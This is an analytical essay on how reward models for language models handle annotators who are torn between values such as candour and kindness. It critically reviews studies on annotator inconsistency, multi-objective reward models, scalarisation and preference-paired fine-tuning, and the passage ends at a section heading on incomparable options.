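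To build individual reward models, Blair and colleagues had 21 people teach a system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. The participants watched a simulated farm worker pick apples near its neighbours' orchards, then said whether it had acted respectfully and why. A language model inferred their likely reasons and suggested others to consider, such as whether the worker stole apples or picked up litter. Nine more people did something similar for ethical decisions by self-driving cars. Participants' definitions varied widely, and the individual models captured them significantly more accurately than the baseline systems.

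This is a good argument against pooling when people have settled views. But the system keeps asking about the cases where its predictions are least certain until the uncertainty falls below a threshold, which assumes that more questions will resolve it. Suppose a developer fits a weight to each of 100 conflicted people, using 300 questions per person, and then counts whichever option each fitted model scores higher, A+ or B, as one vote. A+ would get about 98 votes, whereas the people's own pooled answers would have split 62 to 38. Modelling them one by one therefore makes a group in which nobody has a settled preference look almost unanimous.

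## What repeated ratings by the same person reveal

Before fitting a weight to each of those 100 conflicted people, a developer should check whether they have settled weights. Anonymous labels can't show this, or even which reply a population values more on average.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* treats a population as a mix of user types, each with its own reward function, and proves that nobody can use anonymous comparisons to reliably rank replies by average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues had shown this for annotators who always pick the reply they prefer. The newer proof also covers annotators who make mistakes, as long as their chance of picking a reply changes continuously with the difference in reward.

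One version of the proof concentrates a population's preference in a few people. Suppose everyone prefers reply A to reply B by one unit of reward. Now replace them with a population in which one person in 10,000 prefers A by 10,000 units and the rest are indifferent. The average preference for A is still one unit, but the indifferent people answer at random, so A wins only 50.005% of comparisons. If the one person in 10,000 preferred B by the same amount instead, A would win 49.995%. Making these people rarer and their preferences proportionally stronger brings both figures as close to 50% as we like, so no fixed number of labels is enough to learn which reply has the higher average reward.

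A second result in the paper, which applies more directly to the two crowds, concerns how much the types differ in the reward they attach to choosing A over B. Most practical learning methods add up a loss for each label and minimise the total. With plenty of anonymous data, such a method can learn only the share of annotators who choose each reply in a pair. These shares are the same in the divided and the conflicted crowd, so the method must give the same estimate of this difference for both, although people differ from one another only in the divided crowd.

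### Two labels from one person

The paper's remedy requires very little extra information. For each label, the developer needs one other label that they know came from the same person. A model trained on these pairs of labels can then estimate two probabilities for a randomly chosen person who compares A with B twice:

J₁ = probability of choosing A both times

J₂ = probability of choosing A first and B second

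Variance between people in the chance of choosing A = J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²

In the divided crowd, half the people always choose A, so J₁ is 0.5, J₂ is 0 and the variance is 0.25. In the conflicted crowd, each answer is an independent draw, so J₁ and J₂ are both 0.25 and the variance is 0. A person's two answers always match in the divided crowd, but match only 50% of the time in the conflicted one.

When a crowd is divided because its members have different preferences, someone who picks the frank reply to one question will tend to pick the frank reply to similar questions. A model can learn this from pairs of different questions answered by the same person, so nobody has to answer the same question twice.

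The paper also uses the variance to correct direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In a simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured options in the middle, and the corrected version favoured those with the highest average reward. If every type labels every pair of replies, a developer can train a language model directly towards the highest average reward, but only by learning from the pairs on which all the types agree. The paper proves that with more than three types, any loss function that reaches this goal must ignore the other pairs. It suggests training a reward model for each type and averaging them instead.

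The contrast between 100% and 50% holds only if the divided annotators always pick the answer their own weights favour. If they chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula instead, someone with a weight of 0.4 on candour would still pick A 27% of the time, and someone with a weight of 0.6 would pick it 73% of the time. Across the crowd, two answers by the same person would match only about 54% of the time. A developer would need more than a thousand people to repeat the comparison to reliably distinguish 54% from 50%.

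A conflicted person may also choose once and repeat that choice, perhaps because they remember their first answer and want to seem consistent, or because they have committed themselves to gentleness in Chang's sense. Their answers then match 100% of the time, and a crowd of such people has a variance of 0.25, just like the divided crowd. Paired labels show whether people behave differently from one another during a study, but not whether a person who answers consistently ranks one value above the other.

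Changing which option people start with could reveal more. Suppose a conflicted person keeps their first choice until an alternative beats it at every permissible weight. If they start with B, they will switch to a kinder version of A only when its kindness rises from 3 to about 4.67, the same rise that would persuade someone with a settled weight of 0.4. If they start with A, they will be as hard to move as someone with a settled weight of 0.6. Someone with a settled weight of 0.45 behaves the same way whichever option they start with. A developer could randomly assign people a frank or a gentle chatbot and check whether their willingness to switch depends on which they were given, although ordinary reluctance to change would produce the same pattern.

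### Do annotators have preferences to report?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should find out whether annotators' answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were often barely related. He concluded that many had no opinion and answered anyway, and called such answers non-attitudes. Paul Slovic and others later found that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whichever considerations come to mind. John Zaller similarly described people as holding many considerations about politics and giving answers that depend on which of them are salient at the time.

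Zaller's account comes close to the conflicted crowd, whose members draw a new weight for each question. Ghafouri and colleagues, however, place unstable answers in a scheme with four categories:

| Category | Meaning | Recommended treatment | Exact repeats in PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference and answers because the task requires it | Exclude or give less weight | 25 (57%) |
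| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgment on the spot from whatever is salient | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 (32%) |
| Measurement artifact | The answer reflects confusion, inattention or a faulty task | Fix the task or screen annotators | 4 (9%) |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, though perhaps not a fully formed one | Train on it and use pluralistic methods | 1 (2%) |

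To look for unstable answers, the researchers searched two datasets for similar items that the same person had rated. In PRISM, people rated chatbot replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with hidden scores from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. They found inconsistent ratings in 20% of similar pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 36% in PluriHarms (240 of 673).

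The PluriHarms figure is a misleading measure of instability. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. For example, they expected annotators to object more to a request for a pupil's personal details than to one about how a school records grades. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings differ in the direction the researchers expected.

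A stricter count gives 78 strongly inconsistent cases, or 12%. In 47 of them, the annotator's ratings differed by more than 30 points on prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. In the other 31, the annotator rated the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher. In the most extreme case, one person rated two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. But annotators rated the first version 15 points higher on average, so other people may also have seen a difference. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse.

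The PRISM figure is uncertain for another reason. An appendix reports 43,933 similar pairs at the same similarity threshold, not 683, with 55% of them inconsistent. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The larger count may include different replies to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently. That would explain why the inconsistency rate hardly changes between loosely similar and identical prompts. The paper's claim that a typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs fits the larger count much better.

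### How the researchers classified 44 repeats

For a cleaner test, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same. The two scores in each pair differed by 35 points on average. Because the researchers selected these cases for inconsistency, the 57% and 32% in the table are shares of inconsistent repeats. They acknowledge that these figures don't measure how often annotators have non-attitudes or construct their preferences.

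The researchers assigned the categories themselves by reading each exchange, without asking the annotators. For each one, they recorded the type of content, the quality of the reply, the gap between the scores, whether several criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. They then made an overall judgment and concede that others might classify borderline cases differently.

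One annotator gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers could not imagine a preference that would explain this, so they called it a non-attitude. Another annotator gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. A chatbot reply that only repeated the user's words received 47 and 1. They inferred that the annotator had not read it properly the first time and called this an artifact. They considered only one case a genuine preference, in which a reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person received 63 and 85.

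Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but none of the cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks. They take this pattern as support for their scheme, but content type was one of the criteria they used to assign the categories. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political values, so the sample is poorly suited to studying value conflict.

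Some of the repeats may not show change over time, because the participant may have seen both copies of a reply at once. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRISM-X* that after the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two replies from the same model at each turn. Given a short prompt such as "Hello", the model could easily produce the same reply twice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) also reports a spike of scores at exactly 50, where the slider stays if nobody moves it. One of the three scores for the greeting was 50, as was one of the two scores each for a reply to a thank-you message, a reply to a request for a story, and another chatbot's echo. A participant who rated one copy and ignored the other would produce the same gap as one with no stable opinion.

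Ghafouri and colleagues reject inattention as a general explanation because inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and answer clear questions reliably. This reasonably answers the claim that careless annotators cause most of the inconsistency, but it does not rule out that annotators occasionally left a slider untouched.

### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

In the paper, removing the more inconsistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers measured this inconsistency across different prompts on the same theme, not across repeated ratings of the same prompt. They used language models to sort the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator and theme, they divided the variation in the ratings by the variation in random sets of ratings by the same person.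 They treated a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences and a high ratio as a sign of weak or missing ones.

This measure penalises people for drawing distinctions within a theme. Someone who sees no harm in asking how a school records grades but strongly objects to a request for pupils' personal details will have widely varying ratings on privacy. In their other analysis, however, the researchers expected annotators to draw this distinction.

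The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, so Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments. But people who judge each request on its details may find more requests acceptable than people who react to the theme. Filtering out inconsistent annotators would then remove a point of view along with any noise. The researchers found no demographic, political or psychological trait that predicted inconsistency well enough to screen annotators.

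The 18.6% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, where the researchers simulated majority votes among five annotators at a time. Compared with votes drawn from all annotators, 17 prompts changed classification when the votes came only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. The paper does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%, or settle whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

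### Could a constructed preference hide a settled conflict?

None of the four categories fits someone with a settled but incomplete ranking, who has thought about A and B and concluded that they are unranked. The paper represents an annotator's underlying preference as 1, 0 or an empty symbol for no genuine preference. The empty symbol would have to cover both people who have concluded that two replies are unranked and people who have no view at all. The paper also says that anyone with a genuine preference should answer the same question the same way almost every time, and suggests that people who match their earlier answers only about half the time are probably producing non-attitudes. Members of the conflicted crowd who draw a new weight each time would all fail this test on questions like A against B.

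Someone with conflicting values is most likely to appear among the constructed cases. Ghafouri and colleagues typically use this category when legitimate criteria conflict and the annotator may weigh them differently on different occasions, as a person with conflicting values would. They also say that the annotator is making up a judgment on the spot instead of expressing a stable one, but two different ratings cannot establish this. The person who rated the Kanye West reply 87 and then 54 might firmly believe that a chatbot should be both balanced and direct, and that neither quality takes priority. They would then have acted on a different quality each time.

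Few of the 14 constructed cases are good candidates for this reading, since only three involved contested values. One of the others was a request for a short story about chicken and dumplings, and the chatbot replied with advice on writing a cookbook. The scores of 100 and 50 are more likely to reflect confusion or an untouched slider than a clash of ultimate values.

The 15-point threshold can also miss value conflict entirely. Across the permissible weights, A's total varies by only 12 points on a 100-point scale and B's by 8. If conflicted annotators rated each reply separately, their scores for the same reply would never differ by 15 points, so the study would count them all as consistent, even though they switch between A and B half the time when they have to choose. The score of a reply like A could change by 33 points, as the Kanye West score did, only if the permissible weights covered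 more than half of the range from 0 to 1. That is possible, but the conflict would be much deeper than in the example.

The category also affects what developers do next. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone picks A in 75% of contexts, a developer may reasonably train on this as a weak preference. For replies with both strengths and weaknesses, they suggest asking about each quality separately or telling annotators which one to put first, such as accuracy over fluency. Setting an order would make a conflicted person's answers consistent by imposing the developer's priorities. They also recommend letting annotators answer "unsure" or "cannot judge", although neither phrase quite describes someone who has judged both replies carefully and is still torn.

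### Readers who disagree but seem to know what they like

A study of short stories suggests that disagreement can come from people with steady tastes. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares stories by models with and without special training in step-by-step reasoning. Seven English and psychology students read 60 pairs of stories. For each pair, they chose the better story on five qualities (authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity) and then the better one overall. They could not call a tie.

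The seven readers agreed with one another hardly more often than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.070, and pairs of readers chose the same overall winner 52% of the time. But each reader's overall choices were related to their judgments about particular qualities. For six of the seven, Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement, was between 0.47 and 0.83 for the quality most closely tied to their overall preference. Two readers seemed to rely mainly on engagement and authenticity, while two others considered several qualities. The researchers conclude that people disagreed because they weighed the qualities differently, not because they answered at random.

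This looks more like the divided crowd than a group with non-attitudes. Other signs also suggest that the readers took the task seriously. They typically spent two to seven minutes on a pair, and all seven readers chose the same winner for three pairs.

Different weights cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the running example, everyone agrees on how candid and how kind each reply is, but the students disagreed about the qualities themselves. Alpha was only 0.037 for authenticity and 0.018 for narrative complexity, and the highest value, for empathy, was 0.186. If the students had differed only in their weights, they would have agreed about which story was more authentic.

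The kappas don't rule out inner conflict either. Suppose a reader cares equally about empathy and engagement, and tosses a coin whenever one story is better on empathy and the other on engagement. If that happens in half the pairs, the reader's overall choice will match each quality 75% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.5. A reader at the lower end of the reported range could therefore be torn every time the two qualities conflict. A kappa of 0.83 is harder to explain this way, and suggests that one quality dominated or that several usually favoured the same story. Readers also answered all six questions about a pair on one page, so some may have picked a favourite first and then credited it with the other qualities.

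No student judged the same pair twice, so the study measures whether a person's judgments are consistent with each other, while Ghafouri and colleagues' 44 cases concern whether a person makes the same judgment again. Someone could choose the more engaging story one day and the more moving one the next, and their judgments on each day could still be consistent if they adjusted their other answers to match.

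In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. One had been trained on everyone's old ratings together, and another had also been trained on each participant's own. Participants preferred both to an off-the-shelf model without this training, but adding the individual data made only a marginal improvement. The small gain could mean that many people had no stable individual preferences to learn, but it could also mean that their tastes had changed, that each had supplied too little data, or that the pooled model had already learned what people tend to want when they ask certain kinds of question. The researchers also had GPT-4o simulate each participant, and its individual judgments matched the participants' own far less well than participants matched themselves. People's choices evidently have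 some stability that a simulation based on their profile misses.

### Which answers should change

A developer can learn more about value conflict by repeating several kinds of comparison than by calculating one consistency score per annotator. For the running example, the table shows how often an annotator would give the same answer when asked the same question twice.

| Annotator | A against B | A+ against A | A+ against B |
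|---|---|---|---|
| Settled weight of 0.45 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Indifferent between A and B (weight of exactly 0.5) | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Weight of 0.5, with Bradley–Terry errors | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| No attitude, answers at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Conflicted, draws a new weight each time | 50% | 100% | 53% |
| Conflicted, keeps the first weight | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Four of these annotators are equally inconsistent when choosing between A and B. The conflicted and indifferent annotators always choose A+ over A, which distinguishes them from the other two. Comparing A+ with B then distinguishes the conflicted annotator from the indifferent one. This is the small-improvement test again, but with repeated choices instead of a report that neither option seems better.

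Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add about 5% to annotation costs. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. Including pairs like A+ and A among the repeats would cost no more. But real replies rarely differ in only one respect, so a developer would have to write some of these pairs.

Even the full pattern of 50%, 100% and 53% has more than one explanation. The person may never have considered how to trade off candour and kindness, and so may choose a new weight each time, or they may have thought about it for years and believe that no single weight is correct. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that some unformed attitudes may settle with deliberation, so a developer could give people time to think and then repeat the questions. If the answers still change, it is less likely that the person just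 hadn't thought about the trade-off. If they stop changing, the person may have discovered what they prefer, or may have picked a side and kept to it.

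## A separate score for each value

A developer can avoid making annotators weigh candour against kindness by having them rate every reply on each quality, then training a model to predict both ratings. The model outputs a vector reward, which is a list with one score per value. In the worried brother's case, reply A would score (9, 3) and reply B would score (4, 8). Unlike mixture models and latent user variables, which divide reward by person, a vector reward divides it by value, so it can represent a conflict between two values within one person.

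In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) present a model of this kind, ArmoRM, which predicts 19 scores for each reply, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They argue that pairwise comparisons lose information, because a pair of replies rated 5 and 1 gets the same label as a pair rated 3 and 2. ArmoRM instead learns from the ratings themselves, by minimising the squared error of its predictions.

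Ranking replies requires a single score for each, so ArmoRM takes a weighted sum of the nineteen scores. Turning several scores into one is called scalarisation. A small second network, the gating layer, sets the weights based on the prompt, and the weights add up to one.

On RewardBench, a test of reward models, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model it builds on and 89.3 for a model more than 40 times its size. The method clearly works in practice, but ArmoRM differs from the single-score model in its scores, weights and training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the separate scores contributed.

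### From several scores to one

In the roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues use the term "commensurating function" for any function that combines several objectives into a single number. They apply such functions to the benchmark results of whole models, but the weighted total of candour and kindness in the running example also fits the definition.

They recommend that developers report every separate score and make any combination explicit, so that others can propose different trade-offs. Without a commensurating function, all a developer can do is look for Pareto dominance, where one option is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. A+ dominates A, but neither A+ nor B dominates the other. (Such a conflict between scores need not leave two options unranked, since one may still be clearly better overall.)

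Once the developer fixes a weight, every pair of replies has a ranking:

| Weight on candour | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Below 0.476 | B > A+ > A |
| Between 0.476 and 0.5 | A+ > B > A |
| Exactly 0.5 | A+ > A = B |
| Above 0.5 | A+ > A > B |

A conflicted person prefers A+ to A but does not rank either against B. No row of the table describes this person. The closest row, the tie at 0.5, describes someone who is indifferent.

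A more complicated formula than a weighted sum doesn't help. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighted sums can never select certain compromises. Take a reply D that scores (6, 5). Neither A nor B dominates it, but at every weight w, at least one of them has a higher total than D's 5 + w. A developer who ranks replies by their lowest score would choose D, because its lowest score is 5, compared with 4 for B and 3 for A. But this rule also produces one number per reply and therefore a complete ranking. It even treats A+ and A as equal, because both score 3 for kindness.

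Vamplew and colleagues also note that no scalar can represent a lexicographic ordering, such as the priorities of someone who refuses to trade any candour for kindness. If candour can take any value from 0 to 10, each level of candour would need its own stretch of the number line to hold all the levels of kindness, and there are more levels of candour than separate stretches. But that person's ranking is still complete, so a vector reward can express priorities that a single score cannot and still fail to represent someone who is torn between two options.

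Developers who want a strict priority often approximate it with a number. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a system that trains language models to propose scientific ideas and checks each idea against nine criteria. Five of them, including feasibility and grounding, are primary. If an idea meets at least four of the five, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of criteria it meets. This formula can reverse the intended priority, because an idea that meets three primary criteria and all four secondary ones earns 7, while an idea that meets all nine earns only 5.

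Someone also has to choose the weights. *REMOR* (2025), which describes a system for writing peer reviews, compares equal weights with weights fitted to human preferences. In the first fit, some weights came out negative, which would penalise a review for being better in some respect. The researchers considered this unreasonable, so they required positive weights and adjusted them to keep any aspect from dropping out entirely. The final weights therefore reflect the developers' judgment as well as the data. According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, engineers working on self-driving cars similarly tune the weights on safety, comfort and progress in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the result is a defensible ethical judgment.

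*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that a high overall score guarantees a minimum combined score on the separate attributes, provided that the two are positively correlated. This is some reassurance for developers who use a single score. The paper considers the correlation a fair assumption because annotators normally choose the reply with the higher total. But A and B both total 12, because one reply's advantage in candour exactly offsets the other's in kindness, so the assumption doesn't settle which one they would choose.

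Keeping the scores separate still makes a system easier to adjust. Vamplew and colleagues argue that a system that has learned about each objective can adapt almost immediately when its goals change. If the brother asks the chatbot to be blunt, a developer with separate scores can raise the weight on candour without collecting new labels.

### Listing values without weighing them

In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built a model that lists the values bearing on a situation and can stop before weighing them against each other. To build it, they had GPT-4 generate about 218,000 values, rights and duties for 31,000 situations that people had described, then trained a smaller model on the results. The model estimates how relevant each value is and whether it supports or opposes the action. In one of their examples, telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, honesty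 opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it. In a check of a tenth of the data, all three annotators approved 91% of the entries.

A list like this describes a torn person better than any ranking does, because it keeps both values and does not declare a winner. But the researchers also show how to get a verdict from it:

verdict on an action = sum over all values of (relevance × support)

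This function puts different values on a common scale, but its weights are questionable because the relevance score estimates whether a value bears on the situation, not how much it should count. Honesty and a friend's well-being are both relevant to the lie, but one might still matter more. If both get the same relevance score, they cancel out, and the verdict is as neutral as it would be if neither mattered.

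The researchers found that the balance between supporting and opposing values was more useful for flagging difficult cases. The more even the balance, the more likely a situation was to come from a set that other researchers had classed as ambiguous or controversial. A chatbot could treat an even balance as a sign to be careful, though this would not show whether people disagree about the case or whether each of them is undecided.

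### Training on both sides of a conflict

A developer can let the user set the weights instead of fixing them. The roadmap proposes benchmarks that reward models for following such settings. Suppose a benchmark tests a model with the weight on candour set to 0.4 and then to 0.6, and adds the two scores. A model that sends B at the first setting and A at the second earns 6.4 + 6.6 = 13 points, while a model that always sends A earns 12. But the user has to know which setting they want.

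Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, apply a similar idea to contradictory preferences within one person. They observe that someone who is cautious in one situation may readily take a risk in another, depending on the task or their mood. Their method, Preference-Paired Fine-Tuning (PFT), trains a language model directly, without a reward model. Each training example consists of a scenario x, two opposing preferences p⁺ and p⁻, and an answer that suits each preference, y⁺ and y⁻. The loss is the average over all examples of:

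λ₊ × [−log π(y⁺, given x and p⁺)] + λ₋ × [−log π(y⁻, given x and p⁻)]

Here π is the probability that the model gives the answer when it sees both the scenario and the preference. The two λs set how much each side counts during training. Every update uses both sides at once. Alternating between them could make the result depend on which came first.

For the worried brother, the model would learn to send A when the prompt specifies candour and B when it specifies kindness. These replies conflict, but the model doesn't have to reconcile them because they belong to different prompts. It can learn both perfectly, which brings the loss down to zero, though somebody else must choose which value to specify. If the prompts specified neither, the model could do no better than give each reply half the time, for a loss of 2 × log 2, or about 1.39 (with both λs at 1).

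The λs do not represent how a person weighs the two values either. Halving λ₋ makes training push the model less strongly toward the kindness answers, but the ideal answers stay the same.

To test the method, the researchers had GPT-4o write 4,652 items for a dataset called Value Conflict Dilemma. The items cover four conflicts: taking or avoiding risks, competing or collaborating, immediate or delayed gratification, and intuition or analysis. Each item describes a realistic decision with two to five options and labels every option with the side it favours. Annotators checked 200 scenarios, agreed with more than 98% of the labels, and confirmed that nearly every option fits only one side. Using one-sided options makes the answers easy to mark but excludes compromises.

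In the main test, the prompt names one of the two preferences, and the model must pick an option that fits it. The researchers compared PFT with prompting alone and with four other methods: DPO, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), controllable preference optimisation (CPO) and contrastive activation addition. SFT trains the model to imitate example answers, CPO trains it to follow explicit preference settings, and contrastive activation addition changes its internal activations without retraining it. The researchers applied these four methods to one side of each conflict at a time, and all except contrastive activation addition to both sides as well. The table shows accuracy averaged over the two preferences.

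| Model | Prompt only | Best one-sided method | Paired SFT | Paired DPO | Paired CPO | PFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.9% | 63.4% | 79.6% | 75.9% | 79.8% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.0% | 67.5% | 59.8% | 73.3% | 64.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.9% | 84.4% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 86.8% | 88.9% |

PFT comes first on all three models, by 1.6 to 5.3 percentage points. Most of the improvement over one-sided training comes from including both sides, which the older methods can also do. This improvement is unsurprising, because the smallest model, when fine-tuned on one side only, chose correctly 85% of the time for that side and 35% for the other.

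The figures in the paper's abstract are more impressive, but they need careful reading. The 96.67% accuracy is Llama's average on a different dataset, where ordinary fine-tuning on both sides achieved the same result. That dataset contrasts accuracy with making things up, truthfulness with flattery, and long-term thinking with attention only to immediate reward. Few people feel conflicted about whether a chatbot should make things up. The abstract also gives 8.69 as the highest score for open-ended answers, but paired DPO scored 8.93 on the same test.

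The abstract's other figure is a "44.76% improvement" in matching individual users from a limited history. In the results tables, 44.76 appears only as the smallest model's accuracy at selecting every option that fits a stated preference, a test that involves no user history. The best one-sided method scored 28.0% on that test, so the actual improvement was about 17 percentage points.

In Wang and colleagues' method, if users haven't stated a preference, the model infers one from three of their past choices, and this preference is added to the prompt. This suits someone who reliably avoids risks. But three choices between A and B always produce a majority, even when the user is conflicted. If the model follows that majority, it will choose candour or kindness by chance, and another three choices would reverse the result half the time.

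The paper also argues that training on both extremes helps with mixed preferences, since any preference between the extremes is at most half the distance between them from the nearer one. The proof assumes that the loss for any given answer lies between 0 and 1 and changes only gradually as the preference changes. But a well-trained model gives A a loss near 0 with a prompt for candour and near 1 with a prompt for kindness, so the limit on how fast the loss can change must allow a change of about 0.5 between an extreme and the midpoint. The guarantee is therefore weak for people halfway between two conflicting values, and the main tests include no mixed preferences.

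### Weights and the need to act

*The Specification Trap* argues that keeping values separate only postpones the problem. When a system acts, it must still choose one of the options that no other option dominates. It can apply an implicit weighting, which reintroduces a common measure. It can choose arbitrarily, which the paper regards as giving up the claim to be aligned with human values. Or it can ask a person every time, which is impractical at scale. The paper's example is content moderation, where free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy conflict. It holds that developers cannot resolve this conflict by searching for the right weights, because none exist.

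A system can pick a reply without having a complete ranking. It does have to pick something, because the brother is waiting and sending nothing is also a choice, probably a worse one. But a chatbot that sends B instead of A+ on one occasion need not have a weight below 0.476, or any weight at all, just as Sartre's student need not have had a rate of exchange between his mother and his country.

An arbitrary choice between A+ and B still reflects human values in part, because a system that sends either of those, but never A, is responding to both candour and kindness. Some weights can also be ruled out even though no single one is correct. In the running example, 0.45 and 0.55 are both permissible but 0.05 is not, and a developer who knows this knows something about what people value.

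The objection is much stronger against a trained reward model. As with a personalised model, the same weights determine the outcome of every conversation like the brother's, even though no one may have chosen them.

People can also make the trade-off without ruling on every case. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* describes a study of how to allocate donated livers in the United States. Sharing organs across a wider area helps the sickest patients but lengthens transport times. The researchers simulated hundreds of possible rules, recorded each rule's effects on deaths, regional inequality and transport distance, and left policymakers to choose among the undominated rules. Once they choose, the rule ranks every patient automatically, for example by urgency minus a penalty for distance. This brings back a common measure, but people chose it after seeing the alternatives, and they can revise it.

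Another reply is that weights can depend on context. ArmoRM's developers considered fixed weights too rigid because safety should count heavily when a prompt might draw out a dangerous answer and much less when a student wants help with mathematics. A value pluralist can agree that a chatbot should give candour more weight when the brother asks for the odds than when he says he can't sleep.

ArmoRM's gating layer lets the weights vary with context, but this does not help a person who is torn within a single context. For any one prompt, the layer produces a single set of weights, which ranks A, A+ and B completely. It also learns from pairwise comparisons, through the Bradley–Terry loss, so it can represent conflict as indifference, just as LoRe's design does.

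### The reasons behind a preference

Even the right weights would leave out why people hold their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it records only that one option ranks above another. Values such as honesty and helpfulness are "thick" because they describe something as well as evaluate it. Two people may both prefer B to A, one because the brother is frightened and the other because the test results are still uncertain. If the results are then confirmed, only the second person loses their reason for preferring B, and no one could predict this difference from their earlier choices.

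Separate scores for candour and kindness partly answer this criticism, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think they oversimplify evaluation. To judge whether an action is helpful, someone has to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action contributes to it. Likewise, how kind reply B is depends on what the brother wants to know, and a vague answer could be cruel if he has to make a decision tonight. Everyone in the running example is assumed to agree on the scores, which hides this difficulty. The students who compared short stories barely agreed about which was more authentic.

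Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling human decisions in three stages, which they call Evaluate, Commensurate, Decide. For the brother, the stages might go like this:

1. Evaluate: judge each reply separately for candour and for kindness.
2. Commensurate: weigh the values as far as the context allows. If all weights from 0.4 to 0.6 are permissible, A+ ranks above A, but neither ranks above or below B.
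3. Decide: choose a reply that is consistent with this partial ranking.

Unlike a commensurating function, the second stage can leave some pairs unranked. It can also record why the person made a particular trade-off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose this as a framework for describing people, but do not test it against data. They also acknowledge that choices alone may not reveal a person's evaluative concepts.

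In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend this criticism, arguing that preferences mix values with impulses, social pressure and addiction, so a person who scrolls compulsively looks like someone who values scrolling. Preferences also cannot represent that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. Edelman and colleagues find unstructured text too vague for describing values as well. If a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful could justify giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts without solving the problems.

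They recommend "thick models of value", which specify what can count as a value and how values relate, but not which values people should hold. One such model, by Klingefjord and others, defines values as the things a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. The researchers asked people how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interview led participants to say what they would pay attention to when choosing their words, such as whether the words were supportive or compassionate, rather than answer with slogans such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice".

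Edelman and colleagues also discuss a conflict much like the one between candour and kindness. They suggest that when honesty clashes with tact, people may find a more comprehensive value, such as respect for the person they are talking to, that explains when each should come first. Weights can give one option a higher score, but they cannot provide this kind of explanation. If the brother has asked directly about the risks, respect may require telling him, which would give someone torn between A and B a reason to choose A.

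Such a value will not always be available, and it may bring the same conflict back. If the brother asks about the risks but also says he can't bear bad news tonight, respect for his question favours A and respect for his plea favours B. The monist's appeal to well-being has the same problem. Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations, so there is little evidence yet of how often this kind of reflection resolves a conflict.

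## Letting annotators answer that two options are incomparable

Thinking about respect may resolve some conflicts between candour and kindness, but annotators who are still torn between A and B usually have to pick one. This forced choice is why a developer with one anonymous label per person can't tell the divided crowd from the conflicted one. If the interface had another button for "neither is better, and they aren't equally good", the divided crowd would still split evenly between A and B, because each member prefers one of them. Everyone in the conflicted crowd would press the new button, provided they understood it, so the developer could tell the two crowds apart.

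Computer scientists usually call this answer "incomparable". An annotator who thinks A and B are on a par, or that "better" is vague, could also choose it, since the label records only that the annotator does not rank the pair.

### What forced choice does to the data

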